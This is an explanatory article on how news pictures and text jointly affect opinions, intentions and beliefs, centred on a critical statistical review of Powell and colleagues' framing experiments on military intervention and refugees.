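# How images and text together shape beliefs about news and about AI

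## What is a frame, and how do researchers separate the effect of a picture from that of its text?

Most news reaches readers as a picture with words, which may be a full article, a headline, a social media post or a caption. Researchers in communication and psychology study how the picture and words together change what people think about an event, what they believe is true and what they are willing to do. The same questions arise for news about artificial intelligence (AI) and for the labels that platforms put on AI-made pictures. Much of this work is called framing research. In *The multimodal turn in framing paradigm*, Xu (2025) reviewed 553 journal articles on visual framing from 1979 to 2023 and found that they rarely examined how pictures and words affect each other.

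### Frames in words and in pictures

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects stand out and so suggests how to judge it. Scholars have never settled on a single definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*. In one well-known definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection favours a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists using it presented a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A single news item may do only some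 of these four things.

Wording alone can have a large effect. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. Of those who read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22 percent chose it. The framing effect, the difference in answers caused by seeing one frame and not another, was 50 percentage points.

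Different news frames rarely present exactly the same facts. A reporter who dwells on a policy's dangers gives readers different information from one who dwells on its benefits, so part of a news frame's effect may come from what readers learn.

Pictures of the war in Bosnia show how images frame an event. *A Clearer Picture* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) describes how images of belligerent militants at first drew attention to the risks of intervening. It says that after Srebrenica fell in 1995, graphic images of the massacre of thousands of Bosniaks highlighted the outside world's obligation to intervene. Headlines alone could produce much the same two frames. Two invented examples are "Peacekeepers would face a well-armed enemy" and "World stood by as thousands died".

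The words of an item carry its text frame, and the picture carries its image frame. The two form a congruent pair when they agree and an incongruent pair when they are opposed, as when a headline about a well-armed enemy runs above a photograph of victims.

A photograph's framing depends mostly on what it shows, but also on how it is taken. *Integrative Framing Analysis* (Dan, 2018) lists the usual readings: a camera placed below a person tends to make that person look powerful, a close-up suggests intimacy, and a long shot suggests distance. Viewers may read a shot differently, so researchers have to decide which frame a photograph carries, often by sorting pictures by what they show. Dan cites a study of the 2003 toppling of Saddam Hussein's statue that classed photographs of triumphant people as a "victory" frame.

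### What pictures and words can each do

A photograph shows a particular person in a particular place, and a viewer takes it in at a glance. Even a long paragraph describing the same face would leave most of it out. A photograph also has a physical connection to its subject, which had to be in front of the camera. Brennen, Simon and Nielsen (2021) call this property indexicality in *Beyond (Mis)Representation*. This connection is why people accept photographs as evidence that something happened. A picture generated by AI lacks it, though it may look exactly like a photograph.

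Writers can state things that are hard or impossible to show in a photograph. A photograph of a burnt-out house does not show who set the fire, or whether it burned last week or ten years ago. Photographers also cannot easily show that something did *not* happen. *Can pictures say no or not?* (2014) disputes linguists' claim that images are unsuited to negation, drawing on an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements. A red bar across a cigarette supports the paper's position, but people have to learn what the bar means, and news photographs rarely include one. Pictures also leave the links between things less explicit. An advertiser who shows attractive people riding in a certain car implies a connection without stating it and is therefore less accountable for it, as LibreTexts' *Syntactic Indeterminacy* points out.

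So a photograph depends heavily on its caption for the when, the where and the why, and anyone can supply a false one. Brennen and colleagues examined 96 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation with pictures or videos from early 2020. In more than half, the visual served as evidence for a false claim, and most of those visuals were mislabelled rather than manipulated. (The sample came from what fact-checkers had chosen to check, so it is no guide to how common the practice was.)

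### Crossing pictures with texts

Suppose a newspaper runs photographs of victims with articles about the duty to protect them, and photographs of militants with articles about the danger of getting involved. If its readers' opinions then shift, nobody can tell whether the photographs or the articles caused the change. Readers also choose their own news, so those who seek out stories about victims may have favoured intervention already.

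Experimenters deal with self-selection by randomly assigning people to versions, so the groups are alike on average before they see anything. To separate the effect of the picture from that of the text, they use a factorial design, which pairs every version of the picture with every version of the text, including mismatched pairs that an editor might avoid.

Fuller designs add groups that see only the picture or read only the text, which shows what each does alone. A neutral text gives a baseline. Without one, a gap between the "duty" readers and the "risk" readers could mean that the duty text raised support, that the risk text lowered it, or both. Powell and colleagues, for example, crossed two pictures with three texts (duty, risk and neutral) and added two picture-only and three text-only groups, for a total of eleven conditions.

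The smallest factorial design has two pictures and two texts. In an example with invented numbers, researchers randomly assign 400 people to four groups of 100. Each person sees one item about a foreign conflict, then rates their support for military intervention from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

| Invented average support | Picture of victims | Picture of militants | Average for the text |
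|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the duty to protect | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Text on the risks of intervening | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Average for the picture | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across all versions of the other. In this invented example, the picture's main effect is 4.7 − 4.3 = 0.4 points, and the text's is 4.9 − 4.1 = 0.8 points, twice as large.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the version of the other. Showing victims instead of militants raises support by 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2 with the duty text and by 4.4 − 3.8 = 0.6, three times as much, with the risk text. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The picture's main effect is their average, also 0.4, which overstates its effect with the duty text and understates it with the risk text.

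The incongruent pairs let researchers separate the effect of the text from that of the picture. With only the congruent pairs in the table, they would see a difference of 1.2 points (5.0 against 3.8) but could not tell that 0.8 came from the text and 0.4 from the picture.

### How big is an effect?

Whether 0.4 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ anyway. The standard deviation measures this spread; it is roughly the typical distance of individual answers from their average. Suppose it is 1.6 in each of the four groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the picture's d is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. Researchers usually call a d of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the victims would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen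 person who saw the militants about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if the picture made no difference.

Many papers report partial eta squared instead, which is the share of variation tied to one factor once the others are set aside. The calculation goes like this:

- The two picture averages, 4.7 and 4.3, each lie 0.2 from the overall average of 4.5. Squaring that and counting it once for each of the 400 people gives 0.2² × 400 = 16.
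- The variation left over inside the four groups is the squared standard deviation times 396 (the number of people minus the number of groups), or 1.6² × 396, about 1,014.
- Partial eta squared is then 16 / (16 + 1,014), about .016.

The picture accounts for a little under 2 percent of the variation that remains after setting aside the text and the interaction. By convention, 1 percent (.01) is a small effect. This agrees with the convention that a d of 0.2 is small, since with two equal groups a d of 0.2 equals almost exactly .01.

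An effect could also be due to chance in which people were assigned to which group. Researchers compare the effect with its standard error, the amount by which chance assignment typically moves the result, and usually call it statistically significant if it is at least about twice that size. In the example, the picture's main effect of 0.4 is significant because it is 2.5 times its standard error of 0.16. The interaction is also 0.4, but it is not significant because its standard error is 0.32. This standard error is larger because the interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half of the people. An experiment of this size can easily miss a real interaction, so failing to find one is weak evidence that picture and text work independently.

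### Opinion, intention, belief and behaviour

The outcome in the table is an opinion, a judgement about what is good or what ought to happen. Experimenters also measure behavioural intention, which is what people say they are likely to do. Powell and colleagues asked people how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest. Ticking "very likely" doesn't commit anyone to acting, so a study that uses only a questionnaire has not measured actual behaviour, such as giving money or signing the petition, even if its discussion section refers to "behaviour".

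Belief that a claim is true is different again, such as belief that a massacre took place or that a headline is accurate. A picture can affect this belief too, apparently even when it gives no evidence for the claim. When a related picture of this kind makes a claim seem more true, psychologists call it the truthiness effect.

A picture can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. A reader may be certain that the massacre happened, oppose sending troops, and intend to give money to the survivors but forget to do it. A result about donations is therefore a poor guide to what people believe. People often confuse these outcomes, as when a commentator calls a photograph "powerful" without saying what it changed.

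### One photograph is not all photographs

Suppose the invented experiment used one photograph of victims and one of militants. The two would differ in more than their frame. One might have brighter colours, or a child looking straight into the lens. The experiment would show only that people answered differently after one photograph than after the other, and it would be a guess to conclude that pictures of victims raise support.

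Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment with only one example per condition has in effect a sample of one, however many people take part. Their best evidence comes from studies of how far mock jurors trusted children and adults giving the same scripted testimony. These studies usually used one child and one adult, and their results contradicted each other. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. A study with one child and one adult could therefore show only whether that particular child was more convincing than that particular adult.

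Recruiting more participants only makes the comparison between those two individuals more precise. Finding an interaction does not solve the problem either, since the quirks of one photograph could produce it. Even two examples of each kind are too few to rule out luck. If children and adults were equally credible on the whole, there would be a one-in-three chance that both children would seem more credible than both adults, or the reverse.

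Researchers can easily overlook the flaw of using one example to represent a whole category. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists a made-up study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions, and asked what was wrong with it. Fewer than 15 percent of the faculty members who replied noticed that the study needed more men and women. When the description named the pair as Frank and Judy, 63 percent did. Replacing "pictures of victims" with "this photograph" likewise makes the flaw easier to notice in a news experiment.

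Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the images on other qualities. Powell and colleagues used one photograph per frame, plus a cropped version of each, and ran pilot tests to choose images that people found similarly arousing, ambiguous and newsworthy. Matching removes some rival explanations, but the images may still differ in ways that nobody measured.

The better remedy is to use more pictures, although methodologists disagree about how many. Some recommend dozens or hundreds, so that the average holds for pictures outside the study. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten can often be enough if researchers choose them carefully and show the result for each one. In one of Simonsohn's examples, 105 students picked partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The pose seemed to make no difference for Black partners, who were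 chosen 23 percent of the time in one pose and 22 percent in the other. Yet students chose one of those men 47 percent of the time when his pose was constricted and 13 percent when it was expansive. About half of the individual photographs showed a statistically significant effect, but not all in the same direction.

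## Does text shape opinion while pictures shape the intention to act?

The eleven-condition experiment on military intervention described above supports only part of the conclusion that Powell and colleagues drew from it. They concluded that when a news item has both a text and a picture, the text's frame influences opinions whatever the picture, whereas the picture's frame "drives behavioral intentions irrespective of the linked text". An editor who believed this would focus on the wording when readers had to judge a policy, and on the photograph when a charity needed money.

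### What people saw and what they answered

The conflict was the civil war in the Central African Republic. According to Powell's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Multimodal news framing effects*, Muslim rebels seized power in the mostly Christian country in 2013, mostly Christian militias responded with violence, and the fighting displaced more than a fifth of the population. Western media had paid the war little attention, so few Americans were likely to have firm views about it.

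Powell and colleagues used a photograph of victims from *The Guardian* for the duty frame (the "obligation frame" in their paper) and a photograph of belligerent militants from the French magazine *L'Express* for the risk frame. They shortened and reworded BBC articles to make a duty text of 277 words and a risk text of 278. The neutral text had only 209 words because they made it by cutting the phrases that carried the frames. They used pilot tests to match both the articles and the photographs, and the tests also covered complexity and how pleasant or unpleasant people found each item.

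A survey company recruited 1,233 American adults, and 1,082 remained after the researchers excluded people who quit early, gave the same answer to every question or could not see the item properly. Participants first rated their own knowledge of the conflict from 1 to 7, averaging 2.76. Each person then saw one item. Articles stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and pictures on their own appeared for 10. The instructions told even the picture-only groups that the photograph came from news about the Central African Republic, so nobody saw a picture without any words.

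Support for intervention was the average of three ratings, including one for "sending an international peacekeeping force". Behavioural intention was the average of the four likelihood ratings already mentioned, including the one for donating. Both scales ran from 1 to 7. People then rated how much sympathy, fear and anger they had felt while looking at the item.

### Pictures alone and texts alone

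The table shows the average ratings of people who saw only a picture or only a text. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the frames had no effect. The usual cut-off for significance, a p of .05, corresponds to an effect about twice its standard error. For the texts, the test also includes the neutral version.

| Seen alone | Outcome | Duty frame | Risk frame | Difference | Cohen's d | p |
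|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Support for intervention | 4.43 | 4.09 | 0.34 | 0.26 | .05 |
| Picture | Behavioural intention | 3.16 | 2.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 | .03 |
| Text | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.57 | 0.09 | 0.08 | .79 |
| Text | Behavioural intention | 2.92 | 3.17 | −0.25 | −0.18 | .27 |

The pictures alone shifted both opinion and intention, while the texts alone had no significant effect on either. This counts against reading the conclusion to mean that pictures affect only the intention to act.

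The comparison was also slightly uneven because Powell and colleagues pooled the cropped and uncropped versions of each photograph. The picture-only groups therefore had 113 and 117 people, about twice as many as the text-only groups, which had 54 to 59. Averages vary more by chance in small groups. If the pictures had produced the same differences in groups as small as the text-only ones, neither difference would have been significant.

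A fair comparison requires testing whether the pictures' effect differed from the texts' effect, and Powell and colleagues report that test in an endnote. The effects did not differ significantly for support (p = .39), but they did for intention (p = .04). Part of the difference in intention arose because the texts worked in the opposite direction to the pictures. People who read about the risks said they were *more* likely to act than people who read about the duty to protect. The two effects were 0.66 points apart, with 0.41 coming from the pictures and 0.25 from the texts' reversal. If the texts had made no difference, the remaining gap of 0.41 would have been only about 1.3 times its standard error. So there is some evidence that pictures and texts affected intentions differently, but much less that pictures had the larger effect.

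Powell and colleagues had expected the texts alone to have some effect, and they found one among readers who rated their knowledge of the conflict relatively high. At a self-rating of 4.37, the duty text produced 0.60 points more support than the risk text. The text's effect changed significantly with self-rated knowledge (p = .02), and the researchers suggest that the duty frame meant little to readers who lacked the background to make sense of it.

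That may be right, but people rated their own knowledge, and "high" knowledge here means slightly above the middle of the scale. The analysis also came after the expected result failed to appear, and it assumes that the text's effect changes linearly with knowledge. Since the average difference was only 0.09, a difference of 0.60 among the better informed implies one of roughly 0.4 in the opposite direction among the least informed. That reversal would not be statistically significant, but if the text had no effect on those readers, the expected difference would be about zero.

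### Pictures and texts together

The remaining 682 people saw a picture with a text, in one of six pairings. Support for intervention averaged 4.66 among people who read the duty text and 4.43 among those who read the risk text (p = .02). With a standard deviation of about 1.04, the 0.23-point difference is a Cohen's d of 0.22. Support averaged 4.60 among people who read the neutral text, which hints that the risk text lowered support more than the duty text raised it, although neither differed significantly from the neutral version. The choice of picture made almost no difference to support.

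The picture affected how likely people said they were to donate, but the text did not. People who saw the victims rated their likelihood of donating at 2.92 on average, compared with 2.60 for people who saw the militants (p < .01). The standard deviation was about 1.55, so d is 0.21. Both averages are well below 4, the middle of the scale, so even people who saw the victims leaned towards "unlikely". Without a neutral picture as a baseline, we can't tell whether the photograph of the victims raised the ratings, the photograph of the militants lowered them, or both.

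These two effects, the paper's central findings, are similarly small, slightly below the d of 0.25 in the invented example.

Powell and colleagues had instead predicted that frames would work best when picture and text were congruent, and that the picture would have the stronger effect when they were incongruent. They found no interaction between picture and text on either outcome, so a matching pair had no detectable effect beyond the separate effects of its two parts. The idea that text governs opinion while pictures govern intention came from the results. That is a legitimate way to form a hypothesis, but the same data can't also test it.

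### The part played by emotion

The obvious explanation for why a photograph of victims would make people readier to help is that they feel for the victims. Powell and colleagues examined this explanation with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that occurs through a measured step, here an emotion, from the rest.

Among people who saw only a picture, those who saw the victims reported 1.31 points more sympathy than those who saw the militants. Each extra point of sympathy went with 0.31 points more support for intervention, holding fear and anger constant. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.4 points, enough to account for the picture's whole effect on support. Sympathy had a similar indirect effect on the intention to act, at 0.46. Fear narrowed the gap in intention between the two pictures by about 0.1, because the militants frightened people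 more and frightened people said they were somewhat more likely to act. For texts alone, the analysis found no indirect effect through any emotion.

When picture and text appeared together, sympathy no longer had a significant indirect effect. The picture of victims raised intentions slightly through anger (0.04 points), and the risk text raised them slightly through fear (0.05 points). Emotion played no overall part in support for intervention. Powell and colleagues conclude that emotions carry the effects of pictures more than those of text, in both single and combined items. This is hard to see in the combined items, where the two indirect effects were about the same size. They also think the overall pattern fits theories in which pictures persuade by a quick, emotional route and text by a slower, more deliberate one.

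The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the feelings, so they can say that the pictures changed how people felt, but not that those feelings caused the answers. Whatever the photograph shows, soft-hearted people will probably report both more sympathy and more willingness to donate, and the analysis would count some of that link as an effect of sympathy.

The order of the questions is a further problem, because people rated their support and intentions before their emotions. Someone who has just ticked "likely" for a donation may well then remember having felt sympathetic. Powell and colleagues concede that, strictly, they cannot make valid causal inferences about emotion from this design. To do that, they would have to change people's sympathy by some means other than the picture and see whether their intentions changed too.

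### Is there really a division of labour?

The picture's effect on the full four-question scale of behavioural intentions was 0.16 points (d of about 0.11) and was not significant (p = .14), which is weak support for the claim that pictures shape behavioural intentions in general. Only the question about donating showed a significant effect. Answers to the other three must have shifted by about 0.1 points on average.

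Testing four questions separately makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The simplest correction is to multiply each p value by four, which raises the donation result's from about .007 to about .03. It remains significant, so there is no strong reason to dismiss it as luck. But the data support only the claim that this picture made people more willing to donate, not the broader claim that "the image drives behavioural intentions". The four questions may not belong together, because donating is a natural response to suffering, whereas somebody alarmed by the militants might be just as keen to discuss the conflict as somebody moved by the victims.

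A more basic problem is that a significant effect on one outcome and a nonsignificant effect on another do not show that the two effects differ significantly. The claim that text and pictures work on different outcomes rests on this kind of comparison. The text had a significant effect on support but not on intentions, while the picture had a significant effect on donating but not on support.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical, identical experiments that produce p values of .005 and .2. Most researchers would call the first result strong and ignore the second. The first effect is 2.8 times its standard error and the second is 1.3 times, so they are 1.5 standard errors apart. But the difference between two independent results is less certain than either result, and here its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The gap is therefore only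 about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which is far from significant.

The mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which researchers wanted to compare two effects and could easily have made it. Seventy-eight of these articles correctly compared the effects directly. The other 79 relied at least once on one effect being significant and the other not.

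Powell and colleagues report no test of whether the picture or the text affected support and intention differently. The published numbers allow a rough estimate for the picture. Its effect on support was a d of about 0.03, though the printed statistics don't show the direction, and its effect on the full intention scale was 0.11. The two effects therefore differ by less than 0.15, and each has a standard error of about 0.08, which is weak evidence that the picture affected opinion and intention differently. If the donation question is used instead of the full scale, the difference grows to between 0.17 and 0.24, which might well be significant.

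The guess can only be rough because the same people answered both sets of questions, and the article doesn't report how strongly their answers correlate. People who favour intervention may also be readier to donate, and the stronger the correlation, the more precisely researchers can measure a difference between the two outcomes. With the original data, researchers could easily test for a difference by putting both outcomes on a common scale, subtracting each person's support for intervention from their intention to act, and checking whether the picture or the text changes the result.

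The suggestion that a picture makes the text beside it more powerful is also doubtful. In the study by Powell and colleagues, the texts moved support by 0.23 points with a picture and by 0.09 without one, but the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.24, so there may be no effect to explain. Powell and colleagues found it striking that the texts moved support only when they had pictures, and they propose that the photograph drew attention to the article. People did rate illustrated articles as slightly more attention-grabbing than plain ones (4.22 against 3.95). They also spent longer on them, 122 seconds on average against 92, but that difference was well short of significant (p = .18).

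The claim "irrespective of the linked text" rests on the lack of a significant interaction between picture and text. Each of the six pairings had about 114 people, so the picture's effect on support would have had to differ by nearly 0.4 points between the two framed texts for the interaction to be significant. That difference is larger than the main effect of the text itself. An interaction of a more ordinary size could easily have gone undetected.

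### Statistics that do not match

Several of the printed test results are inconsistent. Most of them use the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With two groups, F is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, then squared, so a reader can check it from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

For the effect of the pictures alone on intentions, the paper reports F = 9.74, p = .03 and a partial eta squared of .02, which cannot all be right. With 230 people, an F of 9.74 would mean a p of about .002 and a partial eta squared of .04. The averages in the paper's table are 3.16 and 2.75, and the standard error of the difference works out at about 0.185. Dividing 0.41 by 0.185 and squaring gives an F of about 4.9, which fits the reported p and effect size. The reported F is most likely a misprint, perhaps for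 4.74. The effect is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than an F of 9.74 would imply.

Three more results in the combined conditions have an F and a p that don't belong together:

- For the text's effect on support, F = 3.44 should come with a p of .03, and the paper prints .05. (The averages imply an F of about 3.0, which would go with .05.)
- For the picture's effect on support, F = 0.20 should come with .65, and the paper prints .89.
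- For the text's effect on intentions, F = 0.43 should also come with .65, and the paper prints .80.

None of these corrections changes whether a result is significant at the .05 level. But the paper's table marks the effect of the pictures alone on support as significant at that level, while the printed F of 3.76 corresponds to a p of .054. The finding that pictures alone can change opinion about a policy, which Powell and colleagues believed they were the first to show, is therefore borderline.

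### What the experiment supports

Among Americans who mostly knew little about this conflict, an article about the duty to protect produced more support for intervention than an article about the risks. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 0.04 and 0.42 points on the seven-point scale. A photograph of victims beside the article produced more willingness to donate than a photograph of militants, probably by 0.09 to 0.55 points. Because the experiment assigned articles and photographs at random, both findings are causal, at least for the two articles and two photographs it used. It tested only one photograph per frame, so it can't show whether pictures of victims in general have this effect.

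These findings also come from questionnaire answers, and nobody in the 2015 experiment had the chance to donate. But in the abstract of *Multimodal news framing effects*, which draws on later experiments too, Powell wrote that visuals evoke an emotional reaction that "drives political behaviour". Intentions tend to change more easily than actions. In a review of 25 reports on diet and exercise programmes that had succeeded in changing intentions, McDermott (2016) found an average d of 0.64 for intention and 0.41 for behaviour. If the effect of a photograph shrank by a similar proportion, a d of 0.21 for the intention to donate would become about 0.13 for donating.

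The split between opinion and intention is best treated as a hypothesis, and the first follow-up experiment did not clearly support it. *Framing fast and slow* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2019) showed the same photographs and articles to 1,340 Americans. The picture significantly changed support for intervention (p = .048), but its effect on real donations fell just short of significance (p = .071).

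## Why might pictures and words affect readers by different routes?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why pictures and words might affect readers differently, based on what readers notice, what they feel, how hard they think and what they already know. More than one could be right, but their predictions differ, so experiments can in principle distinguish between them.

### Four explanations

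A picture may only catch the attention of people who would otherwise have scrolled past, while the text persuades them. Powell expressed a version of this view when the University of Amsterdam (2017) announced the thesis described above, saying that images "can draw people into the news" but that what matters then is how they combine with the words and the audience's prior knowledge. If pictures work only by attracting attention, any striking picture should widen the gap between readers of two opposed texts, whichever frame the picture carries.

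A picture may also arouse feelings that make people want to act. In their 2015 paper, Powell and colleagues drew on the psychologist Nico Frijda's idea that every emotion includes "action readiness", an impulse to do something such as approach, avoid or shout. Sympathy should encourage people to help, anger should make them confront the problem, and fear should make them keep away, though the paper's experiment did not support the prediction about fear. On this account, the effect depends heavily on what the picture shows, and the picture should affect intentions more than opinions about policy.

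The third explanation comes from two-route theories of thinking. Automatic processing is fast and takes little effort, while controlled processing is slow and uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Most tasks fall between the two. If pictures lie nearer the automatic end and text nearer the controlled end, distracting readers should weaken the text's effect and increase the picture's. Giving readers a reason to concentrate should do the reverse. Separately, ease of processing may make a claim seem truer. As Powell and colleagues recount, the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly found in 1976 that a difficult message was more persuasive in writing, while an easy one was more persuasive in audiovisual form. But their experiment compared ways of delivering a message rather than a picture with a text.

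Finally, understanding text may take more prior knowledge than understanding pictures. Someone who has never heard of the Central African Republic can recognise a frightened family in a photograph, but may not see the point of an argument about peacekeepers. If so, the text's effect should grow with the reader's knowledge, while the picture's stays much the same. The 2015 experiment, which had the weaknesses already described, found that text without a picture had more effect on people who knew more. Other researchers argue that a picture's effect on opinion also depends on what the viewer already knows.

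### Geise and Baden's model

The theory that framing researchers cite most often here does not involve two routes at all. Geise and Baden (2015), in *Putting the image back into the frame*, propose that readers build meaning from pictures and from text in the same four steps:

1. They notice some parts of the item and group them.
2. They decode those parts, working out what each one stands for.
3. They relate the parts to each other.
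4. They integrate everything into one coherent meaning.

Readers can go back to earlier steps, as when someone reads a caption and then looks at the photograph again.

Pictures and text have advantages at different steps. Imagine a photograph of a man with a rifle beside a burning house, above the headline "Militia burns village". The photograph has the advantage at the first step because it stands out more. The headline is easier to decode, because "militia" has a conventional meaning, whereas the man could be a rebel, a soldier or a villager defending his home. The headline also has the advantage at the third step because it states who burned what. The photograph contains far more detail than anyone needs, so two viewers may come away with different ideas of what it is about. But if readers lack the language or background to decode a text, its frame has no effect.

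None of these steps is an emotion, and none requires a separate automatic route. Pictures and words could have different effects just because they supply different material to a single process. The model is hard to refute because it includes one advantage for pictures and another for text but doesn't specify the size of either, so it fits the results whichever has the larger effect.

### Distracting the reader

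Few studies test these explanations directly. Geise and Xu (2025) selected 72 empirical studies of effects for *Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments*, drawing on much the same articles as Xu's review described above. *Framing fast and slow*, by Powell and colleagues, tests the two-route explanation most directly, with two experiments.

In the first, the 1,340 Americans saw the photographs and articles from 2015 under three conditions. One group only read. Another listened to piano notes about five seconds apart while reading, and clicked the mouse whenever a note was higher than the one before. This task was meant to use up working memory. The third group expected to defend their answers afterwards in an online debate with an expert and another participant. Everyone had 30 to 90 seconds with the article. At the end, each person received a 35-cent bonus and could give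 any part of it to the Red Cross. The average gift was 13 cents.

The text's effect on support for intervention depended on how people read (p = .041). The duty text produced more support than the risk text among those who simply read (p = .001), but the choice of text made no difference among those distracted by piano notes, which fits the theory. However, expecting a debate should have increased the text's effect, and it didn't. Distracted people also donated more after the risk text than after the duty text (p = .028), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

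The text may also have stopped working because some participants did not have time to finish it. Several complained that they could not finish the article and do the piano task in the time allowed. Powell and colleagues removed them, but others may have run out of time without complaining. Those readers would have missed some of the argument, whatever kind of processing it calls for.

Distraction did not increase the picture's effect. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a difference between two of the groups had to be nearly 0.3 standard deviations to be significant.

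For the second experiment, in the Netherlands in 2016, Powell and colleagues shortened the articles and changed the topic to Syrian refugees. The 1,249 participants saw either a young boy just pulled from a boat or violent refugees crowding around a fence. The text presented refugees as victims, as intruders or in a balanced way. This time distraction changed the picture's effect and left the text's alone. Among people doing the piano task, the odds of agreeing to donate to Doctors Without Borders were 60 percent lower after the picture of the fence than after the picture of the boy (p = .016). In the other two groups, the published coefficients imply that the odds were nearly the same for both pictures. (The article presents the 60 percent as a general effect of the picture, but it seems to apply only to the distracted group, which the regression uses as its baseline.)

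This result rests on only 127 participants, about 10 percent, who agreed to donate. Agreeing only took them to a page where they could do so. Neither the picture nor the text changed how much people saw refugees as a burden on the country.

Powell and colleagues describe the two experiments as "converging causal evidence" for the two routes, which is generous. Distraction weakened the text's effect only in the first experiment and strengthened the picture's effect only in the second, so each experiment supported one half of the theory and failed to reproduce the other. Both experiments tested two predictions on two outcomes, and the results clearly supported the theory in two of the eight tests.

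Expecting a debate also hardly changed how people read. In the Dutch experiment, participants rated how deeply they had processed the article at 4.25 if they expected a debate, 4.31 if they simply read and 3.69 if they listened to piano notes while reading. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the effects of distraction but very little about the effects of extra concentration.

### Do thinkers follow the text and feelers the picture?

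If pictures and words affect readers by different routes, people who habitually favour one route should respond more to the matching part of a news item. Powell and colleagues gave questionnaires to participants who had simply read a news item. One measured need for affect, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys feelings. Another measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. A third measured whether people preferred pictures or words in daily life, for example when following instructions.

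| Trait | Prediction | American experiment | Dutch experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for affect | Picture matters more | Picture mattered more for support (p = .046) | *Text* mattered more for opinion (p = .037) |
| High need for cognition | Text matters more | No difference | Text mattered more for opinion (p = .085), but so did the *picture* for donating (p = .034) |
| Prefers pictures to words | Picture matters more, text less | Picture mattered more for donations (p = .073), text less for support (p = .038) | Picture mattered more for opinion (p = .056) and donating (p = .041) |

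In the Dutch experiment, people who enjoy feelings were influenced by the text, while people who enjoy thinking were influenced by both the text and the picture. Powell and colleagues suggest that a picture that holds someone's attention can also prompt careful thought. That is plausible, but it conflicts with the simple version of the theory, in which pictures work through feeling and text works through thinking.

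The predictions about preference for pictures or words held up better, at least for pictures. But the p values in the table are all just above or below the significance cut-off. With three traits, two formats (picture and text), two outcomes and two experiments, there are 24 possible tests, and about one should be significant by chance. Five were, but two of those contradicted the predictions. Researchers also can't assign personality at random, and people who prefer pictures may just look at them for longer.

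### Following the eyes

In *Catch me if you can*, Geise and Maubach (2024) tracked the eyes of 143 students in Germany as they read an article about animal welfare among other news. Everyone got the same text, but some saw it with an episodic picture, which shows a particular event (here, people taking action for animal welfare). The others saw a thematic picture, which presents the issue in general (here, farm animals where they live).

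The students who saw the episodic picture looked at it for 6.4 seconds on average, while those who saw the thematic one looked at it for 3.4, a large difference (d = 0.84). Support for stricter animal-welfare measures was also about half a point higher on a five-point scale in the episodic group (p = .02, d = 0.39). Each extra second spent on the picture was associated with 0.06 points more support (p = .009), whereas time spent on the text did not predict support.

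This is not what the attention explanation described above would lead one to expect. If a more arresting picture pulls people into the article, they should spend longer reading it. Subtracting the time on the picture from the total gives about 13.2 seconds on the text with the episodic picture and 13.8 with the thematic one. The picture that held people's eyes longer didn't get them to read more. (Every student saw some picture, so the study can't show whether an illustrated article attracts more reading than a plain one.)

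Geise and Maubach propose a different sequence, in which the episodic picture makes people look longer, looking longer makes them hold politicians more responsible, and this raises their support for new laws. In their estimates, the episodic picture was associated with 2.90 more seconds of looking, each second with 0.05 points more blame for politicians, and each point of blame with 0.63 points more support. This path therefore accounts for 0.09 points of support (2.90 × 0.05 × 0.63), about a fifth of the picture's total effect of 0.47. A larger share, 0.23 points, went through blame without longer looking (0.36 points of blame × 0.63).

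As with sympathy in the 2015 experiment, the link may not be causal, because students who already cared about animals may have both looked longer and favoured stricter laws. The step from blame to support is also nearly circular, since someone who agrees that politics "does not care enough" about protecting animals will nearly always agree that politicians should pass stricter laws.

### Pictures and feelings

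The best-supported step in any of these explanations is that pictures arouse emotion. In *Effects of Visual Framing on Emotional Responses and Evaluations of News Stories*, Brantner, Lobinger and Wetzstein (2011) gave people the same report on the 2009 Gaza conflict with a human-interest picture, a political picture or no picture. The human-interest picture produced stronger emotional responses.

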